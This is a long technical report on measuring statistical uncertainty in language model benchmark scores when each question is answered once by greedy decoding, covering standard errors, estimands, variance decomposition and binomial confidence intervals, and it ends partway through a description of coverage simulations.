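# Statistical uncertainty in language model benchmarks when each question is answered once, deterministically

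## What a single deterministic run records

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an answer is right. Developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to compare models, track progress and look for dangerous abilities before release. The result is usually the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, and very often the model answers each question only once.

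A pollster who questions 1,000 voters reports a margin of error because another 1,000 voters would have given a slightly different result. A benchmark score needs a margin of error for much the same reason. Unlike a pollster, however, an evaluator can set a language model to give the same answer every time. Repeating the test then produces no variation, so it is not obvious what the margin of error measures.

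### Tokens, temperature and the score column

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the software draws them at those rates when T = 1. At T = 0.5 the rates become 0.69 and 0.31, and as T approaches zero the first token's rate approaches one. Temperature zero therefore means always picking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle the same prompt then gives the same answer every time,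 though in real systems the answer sometimes varies.

A single deterministic run goes through a benchmark once and produces one greedy answer per item, where an item is a question or task together with its scoring rule. Evaluators usually use a program called a harness to compute the score. *Scoring & Metrics*, the guide to the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, describes three steps. The harness compares each response with the reference answer, reduces any repeated responses to one score per item, and combines the item scores into a single figure, typically their mean. With one answer per item, the second step is unnecessary. The run therefore records a zero or one for each item, and the published score is the mean of these values.

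The column records a 1 for a correct answer whether it narrowly beat a wrong one or had no rival. Its entries also depend on the scoring rule as much as on the text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, took one set of greedy answers by the model Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test set and scored it with three rules for locating the final number. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. At least 470 entries changed from one rule to another, though the generated text was identical to the byte. The statistics below take the column as given, so they cannot detect an error of that kind.

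### An invented data set

This report uses an invented reading benchmark as an example throughout. It has 500 questions, five on each of 100 passages. Model A answers each question once, using greedy decoding, and gets 400 right (80%). Model B does the same and gets 415 right (83%). Because both models answered the same questions, an analyst can compare their results question by question and count how often both were right, only A was right, only B was right, or neither was.

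| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| A wrong | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Total | 415 | 85 | 500 |

A published leaderboard would normally show only the totals, 80% and 83%. The simplest calculation ignores the inner cells, which matter for comparing the models, and the grouping into passages, which affects the width of any interval.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

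Under greedy decoding, Model A always gives the same answer to a particular question, so its score on that question is fixed. Chance enters through the choice of questions, since the benchmark could have contained 500 others that were just as suitable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, models this by assuming that the questions are drawn at random from a very large, unseen population. Let p be the share of that population that the model would answer correctly. A question drawn at random then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p.

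The variance of such a score follows in two lines. Write s for the score. Its mean is p. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the mean of s² is also p, and the variance, which is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, is

Var(s) = p − p² = p(1 − p).

If the n questions are independent draws, the variances add. The sum of the scores has variance np(1 − p), and dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n². The average therefore has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its standard deviation is

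SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

This quantity is the standard error, which is the estimated standard deviation of the score over repetitions of the sampling that produced it. Here, each repetition would draw 500 new questions. Because p is unknown, the analyst uses the observed score instead. This gives √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.0179, or 1.79 percentage points, for Model A and 1.68 points for Model B. The standard error is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. It is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

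The shortcut p(1 − p) holds only for scores of zero or one. When items earn partial credit, the analyst instead divides the sample variance of the item scores by n. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 technical report also used the p(1 − p) formula for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For Model A, the margin is 3.5 points, which gives an interval of 76.5% to 83.5%. Model B's interval is 79.7% to 86.3%.

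The 95% describes the method. If a hundred evaluators each drew their own 500 questions from the same population, tested Model A and built an interval in this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain p and about five would not, but the evaluators could not tell which five from the intervals alone. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called the method's coverage. Actual coverage can be lower than the stated 95%, for instance when the questions are few or come in related groups, and much of the statistical work on benchmarks involves finding and correcting such cases.

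Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that AI companies commonly draw error bars of one standard error on each side, which cover the true value only about 68% of the time. For Model A, such a bar would run from 78.2% to 81.8%, about half the width of the 95% interval. Readers cannot interpret a chart's error bars without knowing which of the two it shows.

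### Why repeating the run gives zero

Rerunning a deterministic benchmark does not measure the uncertainty of its score. Suppose an evaluator runs Model A ten times and greedy decoding works perfectly. All ten columns of results are identical, so the score is 400 out of 500 each time and the standard deviation over the ten runs is zero.

The zero correctly describes how much the score changes when the same model answers the same 500 questions under the same settings. It doesn't show how Model A's score would vary on other sets of 500 questions, because every run used the same set. The evaluator would have to draw new questions to observe that variation directly. The formula estimates it indirectly from the mixture of zeros and ones in the column. If Model A answers some questions correctly and others incorrectly, a different selection of questions would have produced a somewhat different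 mixture.

If the evaluator pools the ten runs into 5,000 rows and uses n = 5,000 in the formula, the standard error comes out at 0.57 points, less than a third of the correct 1.79. Nine-tenths of the rows are duplicates, so n should be the number of questions, which is 500.

Real systems can come close to this situation. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate a computer, reports five runs of the model Astra on 50 tasks, with only the task seed changed between runs. The mean score was 90.82%, with a standard deviation of 1.79 points over the five runs. (That this equals Model A's standard error is a coincidence.) In one configuration, 40 tasks earned full credit in all five runs, five earned it in none, and the other five earned it in some runs but not others. If the 50 tasks are treated as a sample from a larger pool, however, those counts imply a standard error of about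 4.5 points for the share of tasks with full credit, so scores that hardly change from run to run can still be imprecise estimates of performance on other tasks.

### One sampled answer per item

Most of this arithmetic survives when the model does not decode greedily, provided that it still answers each item once. With sampling, the model has some probability x of getting a given item right, and x may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The variance of a single score then has two parts. One is the variance of x from item to item, which reflects the choice of questions. The other is the average of x(1 − x), which reflects the luck of the draw within each item. Writing p for the average of x, the sum is

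(E[x²] − p²) + (p − E[x²]) = p(1 − p),

the same total as before. The standard error of a one-answer score is therefore √(p(1 − p)/n) at any temperature, as long as the questions are independent draws. What changes is the meaning of p, which becomes the model's accuracy when it samples.

An example from Miller shows that lowering the temperature can shift variance from within questions to between them without reducing the total. Suppose the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. With sampling at temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. With greedy decoding, each probability becomes 0 or 1, so the within-question variance falls to zero and the between-question variance rises to 1/4. This removes all visible randomness but doesn't narrow the confidence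 interval. Averaging several sampled answers per question would have narrowed it by reducing the 1/6, but averaging repeated greedy answers has no effect because they are identical. Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise.

### Where one-answer scores are still in use

Greedy single passes remain common in software for testing locally run models. In lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference*, the number of repeats per item defaults to one. An evaluator who raises it to 64 must also change another setting, because the program scores only the first response by default. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a standard library for running such models, lists greedy decoding as the default, with sampling turned off. The example settings in NVIDIA's *Evaluation Configuration Parameters* put the temperature at zero. Many multiple-choice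 tests are deterministic without any decoding, because the harness takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Verma's 2026 experiments also use greedy single passes. Qwen3-8B scored 93.18% on the 1,319 GSM8K problems once the limit on answer length was high enough, and the basic formula gives that score a standard error of 0.7 points.

Tests of agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, mostly allow one attempt per task but don't use greedy decoding. Their standard measure is pass@1, the probability of solving a task at the first attempt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe one run per task as standard practice in research papers, model releases and community leaderboards, and complain that authors too rarely state how many runs a figure is based on. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office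 work in business software, also describes single-run reporting as common. Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-Bench-Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, as many as the invented benchmark has items. A model that solves 80% of them in one run therefore has the same basic standard error as Model A, 1.79 points.

Leaderboard entries of this kind typically use the temperature that each model's developer suggests. For the three models in that study, the temperatures were 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, all above zero. The 0.6 was for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Scores produced this way rest on one sampled answer per item, so they are not deterministic. The same is true when a company offers its model through an interface with no temperature control, because the evaluator cannot request greedy decoding.

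### How rarely benchmark papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of how often benchmark papers report uncertainty. It reviews 445 articles that introduced or substantially revised a benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A team of 29 experts coded the articles. Only 16.0% of them, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yet 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching, which produces the kind of column described above, so for most of the articles a standard error would have taken one line of arithmetic.

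The figure is limited because the review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, used a single primary reviewer for most articles, and covered literature only up to 2024. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites the 16% but cautions that it does not mean every reported difference is noise. A lead of 20 points on 500 questions is believable without a test, but a lead of three points, such as Model B's over Model A, needs one.

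Arawjo sees more error bars in companies' announcements in 2026 than before, but nearly all of them show standard errors, often without a label. The only report he had seen that plotted 95% confidence intervals was from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

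## Deciding what the score is meant to estimate

Model A's score of 80% can serve as an estimate of four different quantities, which statisticians call estimands. The estimand depends on whether a reader cares about only the 500 questions in the benchmark or the wider population of questions they represent. It also depends on whether people use the model with greedy decoding or sample its answers at a higher temperature. One greedy run supports very different claims about the four estimands.

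| | The 500 questions in the benchmark | The population of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answers | Exactly 80%, if a repeat run gives the same answers | About 80%, with a 95% interval of 76.5% to 83.5% if the questions are independent random draws |
| Sampled answers | Unknown | Unknown |

Greedy accuracy on the 500 questions needs no confidence interval, because the evaluator has seen the model's answer to every question. The evaluator can run the model again to check that the answers repeat. The score still applies only to the model version, prompt and scoring rule used.

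Greedy accuracy over the population is the p of the basic formula, so Model A's standard error of 1.79 points applies to it directly.

A greedy run gives much less information about sampled accuracy, even on the same 500 questions. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and the model answers each in one token. If the greedy answer is right, the right option had a probability of at least 1/2; if it is wrong, the right option had a probability of at most 1/2. With sampling, the 400 questions that Model A got right would yield between 200 and 400 correct answers on average, and the other 100 would yield between 0 and 50. Sampled accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 90%. With four options per question, a right greedy answer guarantees a probability of only 1/4, and the range widens to 20% to 90%. If the model writes out its reasoning first, even these limits disappear, because the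 greedy text is only one of a vast number of texts the model could produce.

More greedy answers would not narrow the range. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identified", meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine its value.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in February 2026 as report AI 800-3. It uses simulated data and results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks.

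NIST's web summary, *New Report*, compares ways of computing intervals on one of the three, a set of science questions called GPQA-Diamond. The simplest, the basic formula behind Model A's interval, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy. A regression model of item difficulty gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. The choice of estimand can also change the result of a comparison. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

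A short calculation shows where the excess width comes from. Let xᵢ be the model's probability of answering question i correctly. If the questions stay fixed, chance enters only through the answers, and the variance of the average score is

(1/n²) × Σ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ).

Differences in difficulty between the questions add nothing to this variance, because every repetition would use the same questions. The basic formula p(1 − p)/n includes those differences, so its result is at least as large. In a greedy run each xᵢ is either 0 or 1, so every term of the sum is zero and the correct interval for benchmark accuracy has zero width. Model A's seven-point interval is therefore for a quantity other than benchmark accuracy.

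*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) sorts research questions the same way. A report on a published benchmark, or a comparison of two models on the same problems, concerns the fixed set. Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve is usually a question about a population.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives two cases in which only the fixed set of questions matters. One is a driving theory test with public questions, where the aim is to learn those questions. The other is a list of important open problems, such as P versus NP, that people want solved for their own sake. Wang argues that for most benchmarks readers care about the underlying ability, so the confidence interval has to account for the choice of questions. Wang criticizes the confidence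 intervals reported for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because they account only for variation between runs.

Another of Wang's examples shows that a score can be uncertain even when the answers involve no randomness. One model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. On those 100 questions, the second model is better by exactly two. But if the first model can answer half of the questions in the population, the number it gets right in a fresh random set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a gap of two could easily come from the choice of questions. Even a program that always answered "true" would have a score that depended entirely on how many true statements were in the set.

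### The law of total variance

The split of a sampled score's variance into a part for the questions and a part for the answers holds for any kind of score. Write s for the score on a randomly chosen question, x for the model's expected score on that question, and σ² for the variance of its score around x over repeated answers. Then s = x + ε, where ε is the luck of the particular answer. Because ε averages zero on every question, it has no correlation with x, and the variances add:

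Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²].

This is the law of total variance. The first term is the item-sampling variance, which comes from the choice of questions. The second is the response variance, which comes from randomness in the answers. Wang calls them data variance and prediction variance.

One answer per question is enough to estimate the sum, but it gives no information about how the sum is split. In another invented example, model C has a 0.8 probability of answering any question correctly, while model D always answers the same 80% of the questions in the population correctly and always fails on the rest.

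| | Var(x) | E[σ²] | Var(s) | Chance that two answers to one question are both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 64% |
| Model D | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 80% |

If an evaluator draws questions at random and collects one answer to each, either model produces a column of independent zeros and ones in which each entry has an 80% chance of being a one. The two columns follow the same probability distribution, so an analyst could not determine which model produced a given column, however many rows it had.

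Sampling a second answer to each question would distinguish Model C from Model D. Model C gets both answers right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions, and Model D on 80%. In general, the share of questions with two right answers estimates E[x²], and subtracting p² gives the item-sampling variance. A second greedy answer would not distinguish the models, because every model behaves like Model D at temperature zero, even one that would behave like Model C when it samples.

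The split matters to anyone who publishes one sampled answer per question and wants to describe the fixed benchmark. On 500 questions, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is 1.79 points for Model C and zero for Model D. The evaluator cannot tell where the true standard error falls in that range, and can only report 1.79 points as an upper bound.

### What greedy decoding does to the two parts

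In Miller's example of success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding left the variance at 1/4 per question. If the model instead samples K answers to each question and the evaluator averages them, the response variance falls to 1/(6K) and the total becomes

1/12 + 1/(6K).

| Answers per question | Variance per question | Standard error on 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, any number | 1/4 | 2.24 points |
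| 1 sampled | 1/4 | 2.24 points |
| 2 sampled | 1/6 | 1.83 points |
| 4 sampled | 1/8 | 1.58 points |
| Unlimited sampled | 1/12 | 1.29 points |

An evaluator who uses only greedy answers would need 1,500 questions to match the precision that unlimited resampling gives on 500. For questions with a one-token answer, Miller describes a way to remove the response variance without sampling, which is to score each question by the probability the model assigns to the right option instead of by zero or one. When Wang compared pairs of models on the code benchmark CRUXEval, the choice of questions was the larger source of variance at temperature 0.2 and the randomness of the answers was the larger source at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

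In this first example, greedy and sampled accuracy are both 1/2, so only precision is at stake. Miller's second example removes the symmetry. The success rates now run evenly from 1/3 to 1, with an average of 2/3, which is the sampled accuracy. Greedy decoding turns every rate above 1/2 into a certain success and every rate below it into a certain failure. The stretch from 1/2 to 1 makes up three-quarters of the range, so the greedy accuracy is 3/4. (Miller's text gives the parameter of the greedy scores as 1/4, a misprint, since the same passage correctly gives their mean as 3/4. The variance is 3/16 either way.)

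The greedy score is therefore a biased estimate of sampled accuracy, too high by 8.3 points. It also looks slightly more precise than a single sampled pass, because its variance per question is 3/16 rather than 2/9. With 500 questions, the greedy score has a standard error of 1.94 points and a 95% margin of 3.8 points. The resulting interval is centred on 75% on average and would contain the sampled accuracy of 66.7% in only about one repetition in a hundred. Adding questions lowers that rate further, because the interval narrows around 75%.

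Greedy accuracy can also underestimate sampled accuracy. If the rates were spread evenly from 0 to 2/3, greedy accuracy would be 1/4 and sampled accuracy 1/3. Greedy results alone don't show which case applies to a model, so an evaluator who needs sampled accuracy has to collect sampled answers or read the probabilities.

### Benchmark questions are not random draws

The interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a wider population, but hardly any benchmark is built that way. People write questions, throw out the ones that seem ambiguous or too easy, and stop when they have enough. They have no list of the wider population, and nobody could state the probability that a given question would be included. A critic can fairly object that the population is fictional and that the range from 76.5% to 83.5% therefore doesn't describe anything real.

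The objection matters in practice because selection can shift a score by more than its margin of error. Suppose a model would answer 90% of the questions on some subject correctly, and the benchmark's editors are twice as likely to include a question it fails as one it answers correctly. Its expected score is then 0.9/(0.9 + 2 × 0.1), or 81.8%. The usual margin of error is 3.4 points on 500 questions and 1.1 points on 5,000, so the larger benchmark excludes the true 90% even more firmly.

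*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which responses that participants had rejected came up about twice as often as the others in the samples, but the intervals were calculated as if the samples were random. The bias remained as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time.

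#### A hypothetical population

Miller calls his population of questions hypothetical and uses it to study the skill behind the score instead of the particular questions. One way to make this population concrete is to imagine the same people writing and filtering questions again and ending up with 500 different ones. The standard error describes how far the score would typically move as a result. A lead smaller than that could easily be due to which questions the editors happened to write.

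On this reading, though, the population is the kind of questions the process tends to produce. If the editors favour hard questions, the population skews hard too, and p is not the model's accuracy on what its users ask. Imagining a population also doesn't make the draws independent. Five questions about one passage still share whatever makes that passage easy or difficult.

#### Uncertainty from sampling and from design

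Economists face a similar problem when their data cover all 50 US states. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) considers a researcher who has an outcome for every state and wants to know how its average differs between two groups of states. The researcher can compute the difference exactly, so the standard error should be zero. Most researchers report a positive one anyway, which treats the 50 states as a sample from an imaginary larger population that they seldom describe. The paper recommends defining the quantity of interest before choosing a statistical method. This argument supports the critic if the quantity of interest is accuracy on the benchmark itself, because a greedy run that gets 400 out of 500 questions right measures that accuracy exactly and needs no error bar.

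They use "sampling-based" for uncertainty about units missing from the data. Design-based uncertainty concerns the outcomes that the same units would have had under a different treatment, so it can remain even when no unit is missing. For example, a researcher can observe a state's earnings under its actual minimum wage but not under a different one.

A benchmark can have uncertainty of this kind too. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two prompts and gives one to 250 of the 500 questions, chosen at random, and the other to the remaining 250. Each question has two potential scores, of which the evaluator sees one. The formula in Abadie and colleagues gives the variance of the estimated difference between the prompts as

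S₁²/250 + S₀²/250 − S_θ²/500,

where S₁² and S₀² are the variances of the potential scores under the two prompts, over all 500 questions, and S_θ² is the variance of the question-by-question difference between them. If the model would score 80% with either prompt, the first two terms give a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the third can only lower it. This interval requires no population of questions, because the evaluator's own random assignment supplies the chance.

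This reasoning does not apply to an ordinary score, because a single greedy run assigns nothing at random. Even when comparing prompts, an evaluator can run both on all 500 questions and see every potential score, which an economist cannot do. That leaves no design-based uncertainty about those questions, but uncertainty about other questions would remain.

#### A population that exists

Some evaluations have a real, finite population. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) discusses models that screen the abstracts of scientific papers for a systematic review, a study that gathers all the research on one question. If an evaluator has the model's decision and the correct decision for every abstract in the review, the data are the complete population, and anyone who adds a confidence interval must explain which other population it describes. An interval becomes important when the evaluator checks a random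 subset of the abstracts to decide whether to let the model screen the rest.

The basic formula then overstates the uncertainty, because the evaluator has already tested part of the population. The finite-population correction multiplies the variance by 1 − n/N, where n is the number of items tested and N is the number in the population. If the 500 questions were drawn at random from a bank of 2,000, the standard error of Model A's score as an estimate of its accuracy on the whole bank would fall from 1.79 points to 1.79 × √0.75 = 1.55 points. If the bank held only those 500 questions, the standard error would be zero, because the evaluator would have tested all of them.

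The two standard errors do not conflict. With p(1 − p) = 0.16, the total variance divides as

0.16/500 = 0.16 × (1/500 − 1/2,000) + 0.16/2,000.

The first term on the right is uncertainty about the other 1,500 questions in the bank, and the second is uncertainty about questions beyond it. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) proves in general that the corrected formula applies when the bank is fixed and the uncorrected one applies when the bank is a random draw. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses the same division to build intervals for a wider population when the evaluator picks questions adaptively from a finite population.

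This approach suits evaluators who cannot afford to test every model on every question. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat a large suite of benchmarks as the finite population. They use earlier models' results to decide which questions to ask a new one, while keeping the sampling random enough for valid intervals. At best, their method needed a fifth as many queries as plain random sampling to reach the same precision. Developers who hand-pick a subset to save money lose the guarantee of valid intervals. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* cites 2025 work in which no selection method consistently beat a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the models used to make the selection.

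Selecting questions at random from a bank fully answers the critic's objection, but only for claims about that bank. The term 0.16/2,000 treats the bank itself as a random draw from something larger, but people wrote and filtered its 2,000 questions just as they would have for a set of 500. The original objection therefore still applies in full to that term.

#### Clark's argument against fixed items

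Psychologists argued over the same issue after Herbert Clark published *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* in 1973. As Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, experimenters at the time allowed for differences between the people they tested but not between the words they tested them on. Clark argued that words have peculiarities too, and he examined what goes wrong when researchers do not treat their items as a sample.

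*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose that people perform some task, such as spelling, equally well on nouns and on verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds that the nouns are significantly easier. Another picks a different set and finds the opposite. Both results may be repeatable, since new groups of people tested on the same words would show the same differences. Yet both experimenters are wrong about nouns and verbs in general, because they treated their word lists as though they were the whole language.

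Clark proposed test statistics that allowed for variation among both people and words. According to Barr and colleagues, Clark's paper changed practice in the field, and researchers came to expect a result to reach significance both across participants and across items. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that any set of words or sentences has to be a sample, since a language has far too many possible ones to list.

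An evaluator who rejects the population of questions as a fiction can consistently report 80% on these 500 questions without an interval. But an evaluator who then writes that the model is good at reading is generalizing to other questions without allowing for uncertainty from the choice of questions. For that kind of claim, an interval based on an idealized population is better than an implied margin of error of zero.

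Clark's argument shows that items vary and that this variation matters, but it doesn't make a hand-picked list a random sample. In seminar slides on the later debate, Schuurman (2011) notes that Clark's test assumes items are sampled randomly and independently, and that experimenters often don't sample them that way. They may instead match the words in one condition with those in another, which makes the two lists more alike than random lists would be.

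Even when questions are sampled at random, researchers must still decide which population the score describes. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how many times "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach". A program drew 500 lists at random from the 2²⁰, or about a million, possible ones. GPT-4 counted correctly in 48.2% of cases, with a margin of error of 4.4 points by the usual formula. When the two words were "airedale" and "aspidistra" instead, it was right in 29.6%. The first interval was valid for lists of "mango" and "peach", but not for counting words in lists generally, because changing the two words changed the score by more than four times the margin. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin is only a lower bound on the error when other sources of variation matter.

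## An interval for one model when the questions are independent

Model A's normal interval of 76.5% to 83.5% is based on two approximations, that the score is normally distributed and that the observed 80% can stand in for the true accuracy when calculating the standard error. Both work well for 400 right answers out of 500, but badly for short tests and for scores near 0% or 100%, where other intervals that are just as easy to compute do much better. For now, the calculations below treat the 500 questions as independent draws, even though every five share a passage.

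### Four intervals for a right-or-wrong score

Let x be the number of right answers out of n, let p̂ = x/n, and let z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The normal interval is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

E. B. Wilson published an alternative in 1927. His interval contains every accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

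Squaring both sides gives a quadratic condition on p,

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0,

and its two roots are the limits of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

Wilson's interval for Model A is 76.3% to 83.3%, slightly lower than the normal interval at both ends. If the true accuracy were 76.4%, the margin would be 3.7 points, enough to reach the observed 80%, so Wilson's interval includes 76.4%. It excludes 83.4%, where the margin would be only 3.3 points, too small to reach 80%. The normal interval uses a margin of 3.5 points in both directions, so it excludes 76.4% and includes 83.4%.

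The midpoint of Wilson's interval is (x + z²/2)/(n + z²). Since z² is close to 4, the midpoint is almost the score the model would have if it had answered four more questions and got two right. In 1998, Agresti and Coull turned this into a shortcut that adds two right and two wrong answers to the data and then uses the normal formula. For Model A, this interval again rounds to 76.3% to 83.3%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, replaces the normal approximation with exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting x or more questions right, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting x or fewer right. Software finds both from the Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution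 lies, the limits are

B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) and B(0.975; x + 1, n − x),

except that the lower limit is 0 when x = 0 and the upper limit is 1 when x = n.

A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies were plausible before the test. The uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After x right answers out of n, it becomes the posterior distribution Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval

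B(0.025; x + 1, n − x + 1) to B(0.975; x + 1, n − x + 1).

Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this range. A confidence interval doesn't license that statement.

| Method | 400 right out of 500 | 20 right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.5% to 83.5% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.3% to 83.3% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 76.2% to 83.4% | 83.2% to 100% |
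| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 76.3% to 83.3% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

With 500 questions and a score of 80%, these methods give nearly the same interval. On a 20-question test that the model passes perfectly, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the normal interval has no width and would imply that the model never fails. Wilson's lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 20/23.84, or about 83.9%. Clopper-Pearson's lower limit is about 83.2%, the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of answering all 20 questions correctly. The Beta interval has an upper limit just below 100% because it excludes 2.5% of the posterior at each end, so it would never contain the true accuracy of a model that never fails. An analyst can avoid this by setting the upper limit to 100% after a perfect score.

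Perfect scores on larger tests have the same problem. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in generated text, uses Wilson intervals for this reason and gives the example of 180 passes out of 180, where the Wilson interval's lower limit is 97.9%. The normal interval can also extend above 100% when the score is just below 100%. For 19 correct answers out of 20, the normal interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%, while the Wilson interval runs from 76.4% to 99.1%.

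#### Choosing between them

Wilson's interval is the best default for one model's score on questions marked right or wrong. It needs no special software and almost matches the normal interval when the normal interval is reliable. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval based on the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they find that these two and the Agresti-Coull interval perform similarly, and they prefer Agresti-Coull because it is the simplest.

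Clopper-Pearson suits cases where coverage must never fall below 95%. However, its coverage is usually higher than stated and its intervals are wider than necessary, which Brown and colleagues call "wastefully conservative". *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra length and sample size. For Model A the difference is small, with the Clopper-Pearson interval 7.2 points wide and the Wilson interval 7.0.

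The Beta posterior is most useful when the analyst needs a quantity more complicated than a single accuracy, because the analyst can put random draws from the posterior into the formula for that quantity.

### How often the intervals miss

Brown and colleagues calculated the exact coverage of the nominal 95% normal interval and found that it fluctuates, sometimes getting worse as the sample grows. For a true accuracy of 80%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 questions but 92.8% with 98. For a model that fails one question in 200, coverage drops from 94.5% with 591 questions to 79.2% with 592.

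The drop happens because the error count must be a whole number. If the model makes exactly one error, the upper end of the interval for its error rate is 0.5006% on 591 questions, just above the true 0.5%, but 0.4997% on 592 questions. The model makes exactly one error about 15% of the time, and adding the 592nd question makes the interval miss the true rate in all of those cases.

Brown and colleagues show that a common textbook rule for when to use the normal interval is unreliable. The rule requires the expected numbers of right and wrong answers to both be at least five, or ten in some textbooks. With 40 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, yet the interval's coverage is 91.9%.

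Wilson's interval can also have low coverage when the true accuracy is very close to 0% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy slightly above 99.1% makes at least one error on a 20-question test about 16% of the time. Even one error gives an interval that ends at 99.1%, so coverage is only about 84%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which recommends Wilson intervals for the success rates of computer-using agents, describes their coverage as near-nominal with as few as three attempts, but this overstates the coverage for success rates near 0% or 100%.

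#### The simulations of Bowyer and colleagues

Evaluators do not know a model's true accuracy, so they may care more about coverage averaged over many possible accuracies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured this average by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis of the normal interval. They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and for each accuracy they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They built intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the true accuracy. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave nearly identical results.

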